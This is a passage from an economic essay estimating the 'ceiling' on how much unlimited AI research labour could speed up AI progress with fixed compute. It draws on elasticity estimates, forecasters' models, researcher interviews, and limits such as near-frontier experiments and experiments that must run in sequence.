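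## What values have researchers put on the ceiling, and on what evidence?

Published values for the ceiling range from 1, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing, to no ceiling. Nobody has measured it, because no laboratory has had close to unlimited researchers. Some values come from putting economists' elasticities of substitution into the formula for M. Some AI forecasters have used their judgement to estimate the ceiling directly, and a few researchers have guessed how much faster they would work with a large but finite increase in labour.

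### Elasticities from American factories

The best-known elasticity in this debate, Oberfield and Raval's 0.7, describes how manufacturers combine workers with machines. They estimated it from data on individual plants, and it also reflects production moving between plants that use more machines and plants that use fewer. An elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 5.0 if compute's share is 0.5, but only 2.0 to 3.3 if the share is between 0.6 and 0.75, which is closer to AI companies' budgets.

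Other economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to a second-hand report in Davidson's note for Forethought. This corresponds to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87. The ceiling is then between 1.4 and 14 at Ho and Whitfill's central share (s = 0.67), compared with about 2 to 100 if s is 0.5.

Davidson thinks these estimates are only weak evidence about AI research, partly because the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two in many of the studies, whereas AI could raise it by many orders of magnitude. This objection is especially hard to answer because the competing production functions are almost identical over a twofold range. With s at 0.5, doubling labour raises output by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4, 40 per cent if it is −0.2 and 41 per cent if it is zero. Yet the ceiling is 5.7 if ρ is −0.4 and 32 if it is −0.2, and there is no ceiling if ρ is zero.

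Besides comparing outputs, economists can observe how companies change their mix of inputs when prices change, which gives a better estimate of σ. But the estimate applies only near the mixes that companies actually use. Calculating a ceiling requires assuming that σ stays the same when labour is a million times more plentiful, which no study of factories could show.

The factory estimates also count workers without adjusting for ability. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to compare a company where everyone was as good as its median employee with one where everyone was as good as its top employee. Their median guess was that the second company would make progress six times faster. Talent is part of cognitive labour in the thought experiment, so if they are right, a laboratory staffed entirely by median researchers must have a ceiling above 6. A real laboratory has less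 to gain because it already employs some of the best researchers, but the guess still casts some doubt on a ceiling of 5.0.

### Elasticities from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu avoided factories by estimating σ from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's ratio of compute to staff responded to relative prices:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

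Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, with a separate constant for each company. They then repeated the fit with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, by adding the size of the company's training runs as a variable.

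| Scarce input | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Monte Carlo standard error | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 | none |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the Leontief case. With the larger (Monte Carlo) errors, the 95 per cent interval for raw compute is about 1.3 to 3.9, and no value in that range implies a ceiling. The interval for near-frontier experiments extends up to 0.72, which would give a ceiling of 5.9 if s is 0.5. Only the near-frontier estimate is therefore compatible with the elasticity from manufacturing. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the data cover only four companies.

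The two versions disagree because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments became more expensive. Wages took a shrinking share of the companies' spending even as compute got cheaper, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. But frontier training runs grew so fast that an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments.

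Whitfill and Wu mention one possible reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell sharply. However, their data can't support this test, because they set research compute at a third of training compute, a ratio from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, and adding it would be expected to change the estimate of σ even if raw compute were the right input. This overlap also helps explain why the second equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

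The other data are rough too. Average pay comes from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but the rest of the pay data was pieced together from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The staff numbers include people who do no research. The chips each company was using are guesses, and when a company released no major model in a year, its training compute was carried over from the year before.

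The slope of the line may also fail to measure how a company responds to prices, because a company that expects research to pay off may buy more chips and bid up researchers' wages at the same time. Whitfill and Wu themselves urge caution. Their results show how much the ceiling depends on whether the scarce input is chips or large experiments, but they do little to narrow the range of possible ceilings.

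### Judging the ceiling directly

Davidson instead inferred ρ from a judgement about the ceiling. He found it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would make AI software improve less than 10 times faster, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than 30 times. With s at 0.5, ceilings of 10 and 30 correspond to ρ values of −0.3 and −0.2, so he concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

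The judgement came from talking to AI researchers and thinking through what they could do with abundant labour. They could design experiments better, run them at smaller scales, stop them as soon as the result was clear, come up with better ideas and optimise every layer of the software. Davidson argues that a factory has few comparable opportunities, since a washing machine manufacturer, for example, can't learn much by building very small washing machines.

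A ceiling of 30 would mean that some of the best-paid researchers in the world get only about 3 per cent of what their chips could yield. Davidson offers no calculation to support such a strong claim. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and thinks somebody should explore this position.

Davidson's judgement about the ceiling does not depend on the compute share, s, but the ρ he infers from that ceiling does. If s is 0.67, a ceiling above 30 requires a ρ above −0.12. Combining his ρ of −0.2 with this higher share gives a ceiling of 7.4, which he would reject, so it is safer to quote his ceilings than his values of ρ.

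### The AI Futures Model and infinite coding labour

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, released a forecasting model in December 2025. One of its inputs is a ceiling of this kind, the pace of research with infinite coding labour. The forecasters' 90 per cent interval for it is 2 to 201 times the present pace. If their uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the median is the square root of 2 × 201, or about 20 times the present pace.

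The ceiling enters through a CES function for what the forecasters call experiment throughput:

X = [α·(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is the compute for experiments, L is coding labour and α is the weight on compute. The median value of ρ is −0.155, so coding labour and compute are mild complements. With both inputs set to 1 at the baseline, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ), as in the simpler formula. A ceiling of 20 implies an α of about 0.63, while an α of 0.5 would imply a ceiling of 88. The value of 0.63 is only a rough check, because the medians of separate parameters need not fit together exactly, but it is similar to compute's share of AI companies' budgets.

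The exponents of 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. A hundred times as many coders working in parallel count as only ten times as much labour, which makes the ceiling much harder to approach. With ρ at −0.155 and a ceiling of 20, a thousand times the coding labour raises throughput only 2.9-fold, and a million times raises it 6.1-fold. Returns to compute also diminish, so doubling the chips would raise throughput only about 1.6-fold, even in a laboratory with infinite coders.

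The figure of 20 covers only coding, so it is not an estimate of M. In the model, total research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Unlimited coders could run every experiment flawlessly and still use the chips to test mediocre ideas. In the thought experiment, taste is part of cognitive labour, so unlimited labour would improve it too.

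The forecasters estimate that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of research taste gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. They assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution, which puts the mean at about 1.09 times the median. Raising everyone to the 99.9th percentile would therefore multiply research effort by about 3.4. Combined with infinite coding labour, this raises the ceiling from 20 to nearly 70. In a 2026 update, one of the forecasters raised the 3.7 to 4, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. The model also allows AI systems to surpass the best humans, so the ceiling for all cognitive labour would be higher than 70.

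These numbers come mostly from asking people what would happen under large changes, such as infinite labour or a tenfold change in compute. They agree reasonably well with Davidson's judgement that a ceiling below 30 is implausible, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Davidson cited forthcoming work by two of the project's forecasters in support.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

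A finite increase in labour is easier to imagine than an infinite one. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. The researchers then estimated how long this workforce would need to make the progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years, although some chose other periods.

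If we assume a CES function with s = 0.5, each of their answers implies a ceiling. We find the ρ at which 900 times the labour gives the speedup in the answer, then calculate the ceiling for that ρ.

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time with 900 times the labour | Speedup | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
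| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 3 years | about 4 months | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 | 6 to 30 |

Forethought summarised the answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times, which corresponds to ceilings of 2 and about 18,000. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

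The conversion is only approximate, because the scenario did not hold compute fixed. The researchers had to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate and that the AI workers would run on separate chips. They were also estimating progress in AI capabilities, part of which comes from larger training runs that extra labour would not speed up. If larger runs account for a third of progress, as Redwood Research supposes, software has to improve 14.5 times as fast to make overall progress 10 times faster, and the implied ceiling rises from 30 to about 210. To make overall progress 20 times faster, software would have to improve 29.5 times as fast, which is so close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 30 that the implied ceiling has more than a hundred digits.

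Growing compute could also bias the answers upwards. Easy ideas run out over several years, and extra chips for experiments would help to compensate. A laboratory with fixed compute would not have those extra chips, so its average pace over the period might be lower than the researchers guessed. The shortage of easy ideas may also explain why the fourth researcher expected a tenfold speedup for three years' worth of progress but only about a threefold speedup for ten years' worth.

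The researchers also estimated separate gains from avoiding bugs, designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales and allocating resources better. These guesses are not always consistent with the same researcher's overall estimate. The fifth researcher's gains for experiments multiply to at most 1.45, with another 5 per cent for the whole project. With these gains, even if all other work took no time, research could go three times faster only if experiments now take up at most about half of research time, and ten times faster only if they take up at most about 15 per cent. The third researcher's gains multiply to between 400 and 20,000, far above their overall estimate of 20, although the separate gains surely overlap.

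Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional contacts. The interviewers thought the five best represented researchers who expected fairly fast progress over the next decade. The digital copies were also no more talented than the employees they replaced, and they matched hypothetical future AI systems that seemed much further away in March 2024 than they do now. Even so, four of the five people gave at least one answer that implies a ceiling below 4, which is some support for the sceptical position that Davidson thought worth exploring.

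### A hypothetical company and a real one

Greenblatt's guess in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is more optimistic. With 2,500 times the labour, Greenblatt expects a speedup of at least 10, with a best guess of 20. If s is 0.5, these speedups imply ceilings of 18 and about 260.

These ceilings depend heavily on how one counts the labour. Greenblatt counts the automated company's 50-fold larger workforce as only about 3.2 times the labour, to allow for workers getting in one another's way. Each worker also has 50 times as long to work, so the total increase is about 160-fold instead of 2,500-fold. A tenfold speedup from 160 times the labour implies a ceiling of about 11,000. A 20-fold speedup implies no ceiling, because even the Cobb-Douglas function, which has none, would give a speedup of only 12.7. Counting the automated workers' superior talent as extra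 labour would lower the implied ceilings again. These speedups are guesses about hypothetical companies, so they can't confirm a high ceiling.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa's central estimate is that AI has raised the total output of a researcher at Anthropic ("researcher uplift") about 2.5-fold. Kwa infers a 2.8-fold rise from Anthropic's code by assuming that AI speeds up all code equally. If AI helps less with high-stakes code, the rise is between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold, and allowing for wordier code could reduce that to between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold.

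Researcher uplift is only an increase in labour, so Kwa estimates the speedup in AI research as a whole by putting an uplift of 2.83 into Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas formula, which gives 1.77. The formula has no ceiling, so this result cannot be evidence against one. With the same compute share of 0.45, a ρ of −0.2 would give a speedup of 1.73 and a ceiling of 54, and a ρ of −0.4 would give a speedup of 1.68 and a ceiling of 7.4.

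Anthropic would therefore have to measure its own research speedup to within a few per cent to tell a ceiling of 7.4 from no ceiling. In April 2026, the company said publicly only that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress.

### Why large speedups say little about the limit

The implied ceiling is very sensitive to the third researcher's answer. If 900 times the labour made research 19 times faster, the ceiling would be about 5,800. At 20 times faster it would be 18,000, at 21 times 70,000, and at 30 times there would be no ceiling. Nobody can guess the effect of an imaginary workforce to within 5 per cent. This researcher also thought that one eight-month project might take as little as two to seven days, a speedup of roughly 35 to 120 times. With s at 0.5, any speedup above 30 would mean that labour and compute are substitutes.

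This happens because the ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ near zero, while the speedup from a finite amount of labour is not. A large observed speedup can rule out ceilings below it, but it can't distinguish among the high ones.

Small speedups are more informative about the ceiling. If 900 times the labour makes research only three times faster, extra labour must already be adding little, so the ceiling cannot be far above 3. It is 3.1 if s is 0.5 and 3.9 if s is 0.7. If s is 0.5 but researchers get in one another's way so badly that 900 times the labour counts as only 30 times, the ceiling is still only 4.6. By contrast, a tenfold speedup implies a ceiling of 30 in the first case and no ceiling in the other two.

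Experiments with modest increases in labour could therefore give useful evidence for a low ceiling, but only weak evidence for a particular high one. If a laboratory multiplied its effective labour tenfold and its research went only 1.5 times faster, a ceiling in the thousands would be hard to defend, but a threefold speedup would not show whether the ceiling was a thousand or infinite.

### Why the median matters more than the mean

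The median ceiling implied by the interviews is 3.5, using each researcher's answer for ten years of progress, or their only answer if they gave just one. The estimates span several orders of magnitude, so the mean, about 3,600, comes almost entirely from the third researcher's answer. If that researcher had said 30 instead of 20, the mean would have been infinite and the median would still have been 3.5.

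The same thing happens with a single person's uncertainty. Suppose someone accepts Davidson's range and considers every value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 equally likely. With s at 0.5, their median ceiling is 1,024, but their mean is infinite because the ceiling rises so steeply as ρ approaches zero. Giving even a 1 per cent chance to the Cobb-Douglas case also makes the mean infinite. For the AI Futures Model, a lognormal distribution with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 201 has a median of 20 and a mean of about 54.

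Another practical advantage of the median is that, if s is known, the median ceiling is the ceiling at the median ρ, so forecasters get the same result whether they think in terms of ceilings or elasticities. The mean ceiling, however, can be very different from the ceiling at the mean ρ.

The interviews' median of 3.5 depends on the assumptions behind it. It rises to about 5 if a third of progress comes from larger training runs or if s is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and to 17 with both changes. That is close to the AI Futures Model's 20 for coding labour alone, but well below its figure of about 70 when every researcher also has excellent taste.

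## What could raise, lower or remove the ceiling?

A laboratory with unlimited researchers could go faster than M if it had more chips, got more experiments out of each chip, or found ways to do research with hardly any experiments. It could fall well short of M if another input ran out, or if each experiment had to wait for the results of the last.

### More chips, with or without more money

The fastest possible pace is M·K, so it rises in proportion to compute. If a laboratory's research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace would rise to 19 times after one year and 62 times after two. But returns to compute may diminish. With the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65, a 3.3-fold increase in compute raises the fastest possible pace only 2.2-fold.

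A laboratory could also buy more chips on the same budget if it no longer had to pay researchers. Suppose AI labour becomes free and the laboratory spends all its research money on compute at today's price. At the baseline, a cost-minimising laboratory spends a fraction s on compute, so spending everything on compute multiplies K by 1/s. The fastest possible pace is then

M/s = s^(−σ/(1 − σ))·s^(−1) = s^(−1/(1 − σ))

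because σ/(1 − σ) + 1 = 1/(1 − σ). If s is 0.5, the limit doubles, from 5.7 to 11 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 64 at ρ = −0.2. If s is 0.72, as in OpenAI's corrected budget for 2024, the limit at ρ = −0.2 rises only from 5.2 to 7.2, because salaries were a small part of the budget to begin with. Even in the Leontief case, where extra researchers are useless, free labour would speed up research by a factor of 1/s, since the laboratory could spend the savings on chips.

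*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the same exponent, −1/(1 − σ), for a laboratory where people hand over some tasks to AI and concentrate on the rest. The scarce resource that shifts between tasks in that laboratory is human time, rather than money as it is here.

The calculation suits a single laboratory better than the whole industry. If every AI company tried to spend its salary budget on chips in the same year, chip makers could not expand production fast enough, and much of the money would go into higher prices. The labour would not be free either, because AI researchers need chips to run on.

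### When AI researchers and experiments share the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and can use them either for experiments or to run AI researchers. Let n be the labour that AI could supply if it used the whole stock, as a multiple of the human staff's labour. If the laboratory gives a fraction u of its chips to AI researchers and keeps its human staff, then K = 1 − u and L = 1 + n·u. At the best split, one more chip adds as much to the pace of research by running experiments as by running researchers:

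s·(1 − u)^(ρ − 1) = (1 − s)·n·(1 + n·u)^(ρ − 1)

With s = 0.5, solving for u gives

u = (n^σ − 1)/(n^σ + n)

for n above 1. Below that, AI labour is not worth its chips. When σ is less than 1, n^σ grows more slowly than n, so u rises at first and then shrinks towards zero. These are the results for ρ = −0.4, where the ceiling is 5.7:

| Labour if all chips ran AI researchers (n) | Fraction of chips running AI researchers | Speedup |
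|---|---|---|
| 9 times the human staff | 28% | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 20% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 12% | 3.6 |
| 10,000 times | 7% | 4.4 |
| 1 million times | 2% | 5.3 |

The AI researchers' share of the chips shrinks because labour and compute are complements. When AI researchers become twice as efficient, the laboratory needs more thinking for each experiment, but less than twice as much, so it can use fewer chips for thinking and return the rest to experiments. The AI workforce's use of compute therefore delays the approach to the ceiling without lowering it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, by contrast, the AI researchers' share rises to one half and stays there.

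According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula predicts such a rise when AI labour first becomes worth running, so the report doesn't rule out a later decline.

The AI workforce could soon be far larger than today's staff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's inference chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (units of text) a day. They put a researcher's daily work at about 500,000 tokens, which implies a workforce of 20 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Twenty million is 10,000 times the staff of a company with 2,000 human researchers. If all of that company's research chips together could run 20 million AI researchers,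 it would do best to give about 7 per cent of the chips to AI researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems will need no more compute to run than today's models. If they needed ten times as much, the best share would be about 12 per cent.

### Data as another fixed input

Anything else that stays fixed while labour grows lowers the ceiling. If another fixed input has weight d in the CES formula, the ceiling becomes (s + d)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4 and s = 0.5, an input with a weight of only 0.1 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 3.6.

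Data could plausibly be another limiting input. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. But in areas such as mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, using automatic checks of whether they succeeded. AI agents can often test changes to a training program automatically too. Labour and compute may therefore produce much of the data that AI research needs, in which case the formula would not need a separate term for data. This is less true of subjects such as biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive work in the physical world.

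### Cheaper experiments

Better algorithms could raise the ceiling because they let the same chips run more experiments. In his note for Forethought, Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If the pace of research depends on the number of experiments, the K in the formula should be multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A, with A = 1 today. The fastest possible pace is then M·A, where M is the ceiling at today's efficiency. If M is 5.7, tripling efficiency would raise the limit to about 17 times today's pace with no additional chips.

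Davidson thinks this completely undermines the argument for a compute bottleneck, which assumed that an essential input was fixed. There is still a limit at any given moment, but it rises as software improves.

How far the ceiling moves depends on whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed for small experiments as well as large ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study that retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at every size contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6. A laboratory that tested mostly on small models may therefore have gained little from 11 years of better algorithms.

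Dependence on scale could also limit progress more directly. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which a model's capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases. If AI software worked this way, even unlimited researchers would soon be unable to improve models further with a fixed stock of chips.

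The appendix also offers a less discouraging explanation for the historical pattern. AI companies expected to have far more chips every year, so they had much more reason to look for algorithms that would work well at larger scales than for ones that would work better at the current scale. Researchers who knew that their compute would not grow would choose different problems. How much they would find is unknown, because no leading laboratory has had to work with fixed compute.

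### Near-frontier experiments

A sceptic can reply that experiments at a fixed level of capability are the wrong thing to count. As models improve, researchers need to know what works for the newest ones, and they can learn that only from experiments close to the size of the largest training runs.

Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run as

E = x·K_res/K_tra

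where K_res is research compute and K_tra is the compute for training frontier models. The factor x, which is at least 1, measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Suppose a company has equal amounts of research and training compute. If its researchers can learn only from full-sized runs, x is 1 and the company can run one experiment. If they can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and it can run 1,000.

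In this model, efficiency gains cancel out. An algorithm that doubles what the research chips can do also doubles what the training chips can do:

x·(A·K_res)/(A·K_tra) = x·K_res/K_tra

The laboratory can run bigger or better experiments, but its frontier model has improved by the same proportion. If all the chips are fixed and x does not change, E is fixed too, and so is the ceiling. Whitfill and Wu used E in place of raw compute when they estimated a σ close to zero.

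However, a laboratory could raise E by training smaller final models. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its development compute in 2024, so K_res/K_tra was about 9. If the company halved those runs and used the spare chips for experiments, the ratio would rise to 19, and the fastest possible pace would roughly double. Shrinking these runs would normally be a bad idea for a company that sells models. But if software were improving many times faster than today, a smaller training run might still produce a better model than last year's larger one.

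The ratio of 9 also makes it less clear that these experiments are scarce. It would let a company run 900 experiments at 1 per cent of the size of its final training runs for each full-sized run, compared with 33 at the ratio of one third that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The absolute number of experiments does not affect M, which measures everything relative to the baseline.

### Can researchers learn from smaller experiments?

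Whitfill and Wu treat x as a constant, but x might well rise if AI researchers were better than people at extrapolating. A tenfold rise in x would raise the ceiling tenfold. If x kept rising with labour, there would be no ceiling. For example, if x grew in proportion to L^0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour would only about double x, but as labour grew, the speedup would approach M·L^0.1, which has no upper limit.

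One of Davidson's two objections to the near-frontier model is that researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers already predict the results of large training runs using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to a series of smaller runs. But the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. A laboratory that had tried it only on small models could have missed most of its value. Training a new design at several sizes and fitting a scaling law to the results can help, but the runs have to be large enough to reveal the trend.

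AI researchers disagree about this too. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some participants regarded it as an engineering problem, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Two participants said that AI systems can come up with ideas relatively easily, and that telling the good ideas from the bad is harder. Labour can replace most of the compute if good judgement and a few small tests are usually enough to identify the good ideas. If only large experiments can do that, unlimited labour will produce many more ideas than the fixed compute can test.

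Davidson also objects that the near-frontier model "proves too much". He argues that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade as the number of possible experiments fell, but it did not.

The growth rates give his premise some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth of four- to fivefold a year in training compute and 3.3-fold in the stock of chips. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall by between a fifth and a third each year. But the training figure covers growth since 2010, and the leading laboratories' stocks of chips may have grown faster than the world's.

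Even if the premise is right, the conclusion does not quite follow, because labour was growing at the same time. If the number of near-frontier experiments halved over ten years while effective labour grew tenfold, research effort would still have grown 3.4-fold (with ρ = −0.4 and s = 0.5 today), because labour was the scarcer input at the start. That is only about 13 per cent a year, which may not have been enough to keep progress steady if ideas were getting harder to find. The history is therefore evidence against the near-frontier model, but weaker evidence than Davidson suggests.

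### Does the CES formula hold with unlimited labour?

So far, only the inputs to the CES formula have changed, not the formula itself. But many of the studies behind the formula cover only about a twofold range of input ratios, and according to Davidson's note for Forethought, economists use it more for its convenient mathematics than because of evidence for its exact shape.

Organisations adapt, which is one reason to expect σ to change. Davidson observes that studies covering longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ than studies of what happens within a year. He borrows an explanation from Jones, who suggested that a sudden influx of workers soon runs short of machines, but that over time people invent production methods that make better use of the extra workers. In AI research, a million new AI researchers might at first achieve little, because the laboratory's methods were designed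 when research labour was scarce. People might need years to redesign those methods, but fast AI workers might need only days or weeks. If so, ρ would soon be close to zero.

The sceptic can answer that a new way of doing research also needs testing. When factories adapted to a larger workforce, they also bought new machines, but an AI laboratory with fixed compute would have to develop its new methods on the chips it already had and test them by using them in real experiments.

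Another simplification is to treat smarter and faster workers as more labour. This may be right for speed, since a researcher who thinks ten times faster is roughly comparable to ten researchers. But a more intelligent researcher may also choose more informative experiments. Multiplying K by a factor q for the quality of the experiments would then be more accurate, and the fastest possible pace would be M·q. If greater intelligence doubled what researchers learn from each chip-hour, the limit would double too.

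Conversely, more copies of the same AI researcher may contribute less than the formula assumes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that copies of one model share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but thinks that today's AI teams are much less diverse.

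### Research that needs few experiments

Davidson's last argument is that the CES formula treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input, whereas AI research may have several independent routes to the same goal. Laboratories could improve the scaffolding around a model, have models generate better training data, or design much more informative experiments. Each route has its own ρ, and a laboratory with abundant labour would choose the one that depends least on compute.

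A method that contributes little today could remove the ceiling if it needs no experiments. Suppose nearly all of today's progress comes from methods that can be sped up at most 5.7 times. Another method, which needs no experiments, contributes only 1 per cent of today's pace, but its contribution grows with the square root of labour. With 320,000 times the labour, this method alone would make progress 5.7 times as fast as today, and more labour would increase the pace further, without limit. An estimate of σ based on present-day laboratories would barely reflect this method.

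It is unclear whether any real method is like this. The improvements that are easiest to check with little compute may also run out soonest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. The paper predicts that AI will help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with work whose results take a lot, such as designing new architectures. Architectures have no such obvious limit, but finding better ones takes experiments.

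In Greenblatt's toy example, unlimited AI workers do an experiment's calculations in their heads. This rules out a strict ceiling in the limit of infinite labour, but it has almost no bearing on real laboratories. A language model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations per token. Even if it could do one multiplication per token, it would use about 200 billion times as much compute as a chip that did the multiplication directly. A laboratory's speedup could reach a limit of 30 or 1,000 times long before this kind of substitution made any difference.

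### A cap on labour but not on compute

Greenblatt's asymmetric alternative to the CES formula, K^a·g(L), caps what extra labour can add but not what extra compute can. Suppose a laboratory's ceiling is 5.7 today, and its compute grows tenfold while its staff stays the same. In the CES model with ρ = −0.4 and s = 0.5, researchers become the scarcer input, and unlimited labour could now make research 23 times faster than its new pace. In Greenblatt's model, the extra chips raise the actual and maximum pace by the same factor, so the ceiling stays at 5.7.

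Laboratories could test this fairly easily by surveying their research managers before and after a large purchase of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The CES model with complements predicts that managers would put a higher value on extra researchers after the purchase, while Greenblatt's model predicts no change. The managers would be guessing, but even rough answers would help show whether buying chips makes an abundance of AI researchers more useful.

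### Experiments that have to run in order

Some limits would remain even if compute were as plentiful as labour. Suppose an advance requires eight week-long experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. The advance takes at least eight weeks, however many researchers and chips the laboratory has. If it takes 26 weeks today, research of this kind can go at most 3.25 times as fast. This limit does not depend on σ, so it also applies in the Cobb-Douglas case, where the CES formula gives no ceiling.

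Trammell argues that standard models of research overlook this problem because they assume that enough researchers could advance technology arbitrarily fast. For example, a robot factory that hired a huge number of engineers would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Having more chips generally would not let a laboratory avoid waiting by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell illustrates this with a model of 10 trillion parameters. If each parameter were a single bit, the model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Researchers therefore have to use early results to decide what to try next. A single training run is also partly sequential, since each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced.

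Trammell proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets people or AI systems divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. With unlimited raw inputs, parallelization technology is the only limit, and at any given time that limit is finite. Buying more chips would raise M but would not necessarily raise this limit. Better tools would raise it, such as an accurate simulator that let engineers test many changes at once, or software for coordinating teams of AI agents. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, after which progress would depend on how quickly the tools improved.

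The longest wait in AI development is probably for frontier training runs, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each new generation of models needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year. Progress could still speed up if each generation improved on the last by more than it does now. Laboratories could also keep improving an existing model with further training, or use more efficient algorithms to reach the same capability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues think nobody knows how far these methods can go.

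Davidson has considered a model in which the need to run experiments in sequence makes large speedups very hard to reach. In this model, the pace of research at first rises in proportion to research effort and later only with the logarithm of effort. He doubts the model because it implies that expanding research in other sciences should eventually have become pointless, which he says has never happened. The model also requires the kind of coincidence Greenblatt objected to, because returns would have to start falling steeply at almost exactly the level human laboratories have now reached. Davidson still expects waiting for experiments to slow research to some extent.

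## Does a ceiling rule out a software intelligence explosion?

A ceiling limits how fast researchers can improve AI software, but not how good the software can eventually become. Progress can't keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find or the ceiling rises as software improves. A ceiling still allows a burst in which laboratories make several years' progress in one year.

### From research speed to software progress

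Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI systems can do with a given amount of computing, and let A = 1 at the baseline. The usual growth law is

growth rate of A = g·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here g is the initial growth rate and R is research effort relative to the baseline, given by the CES formula. As before, λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With research effort held constant, doubling A halves the growth rate if β is 1, cuts it by 29 per cent if β is 0.5, and has no effect on it if β is zero.

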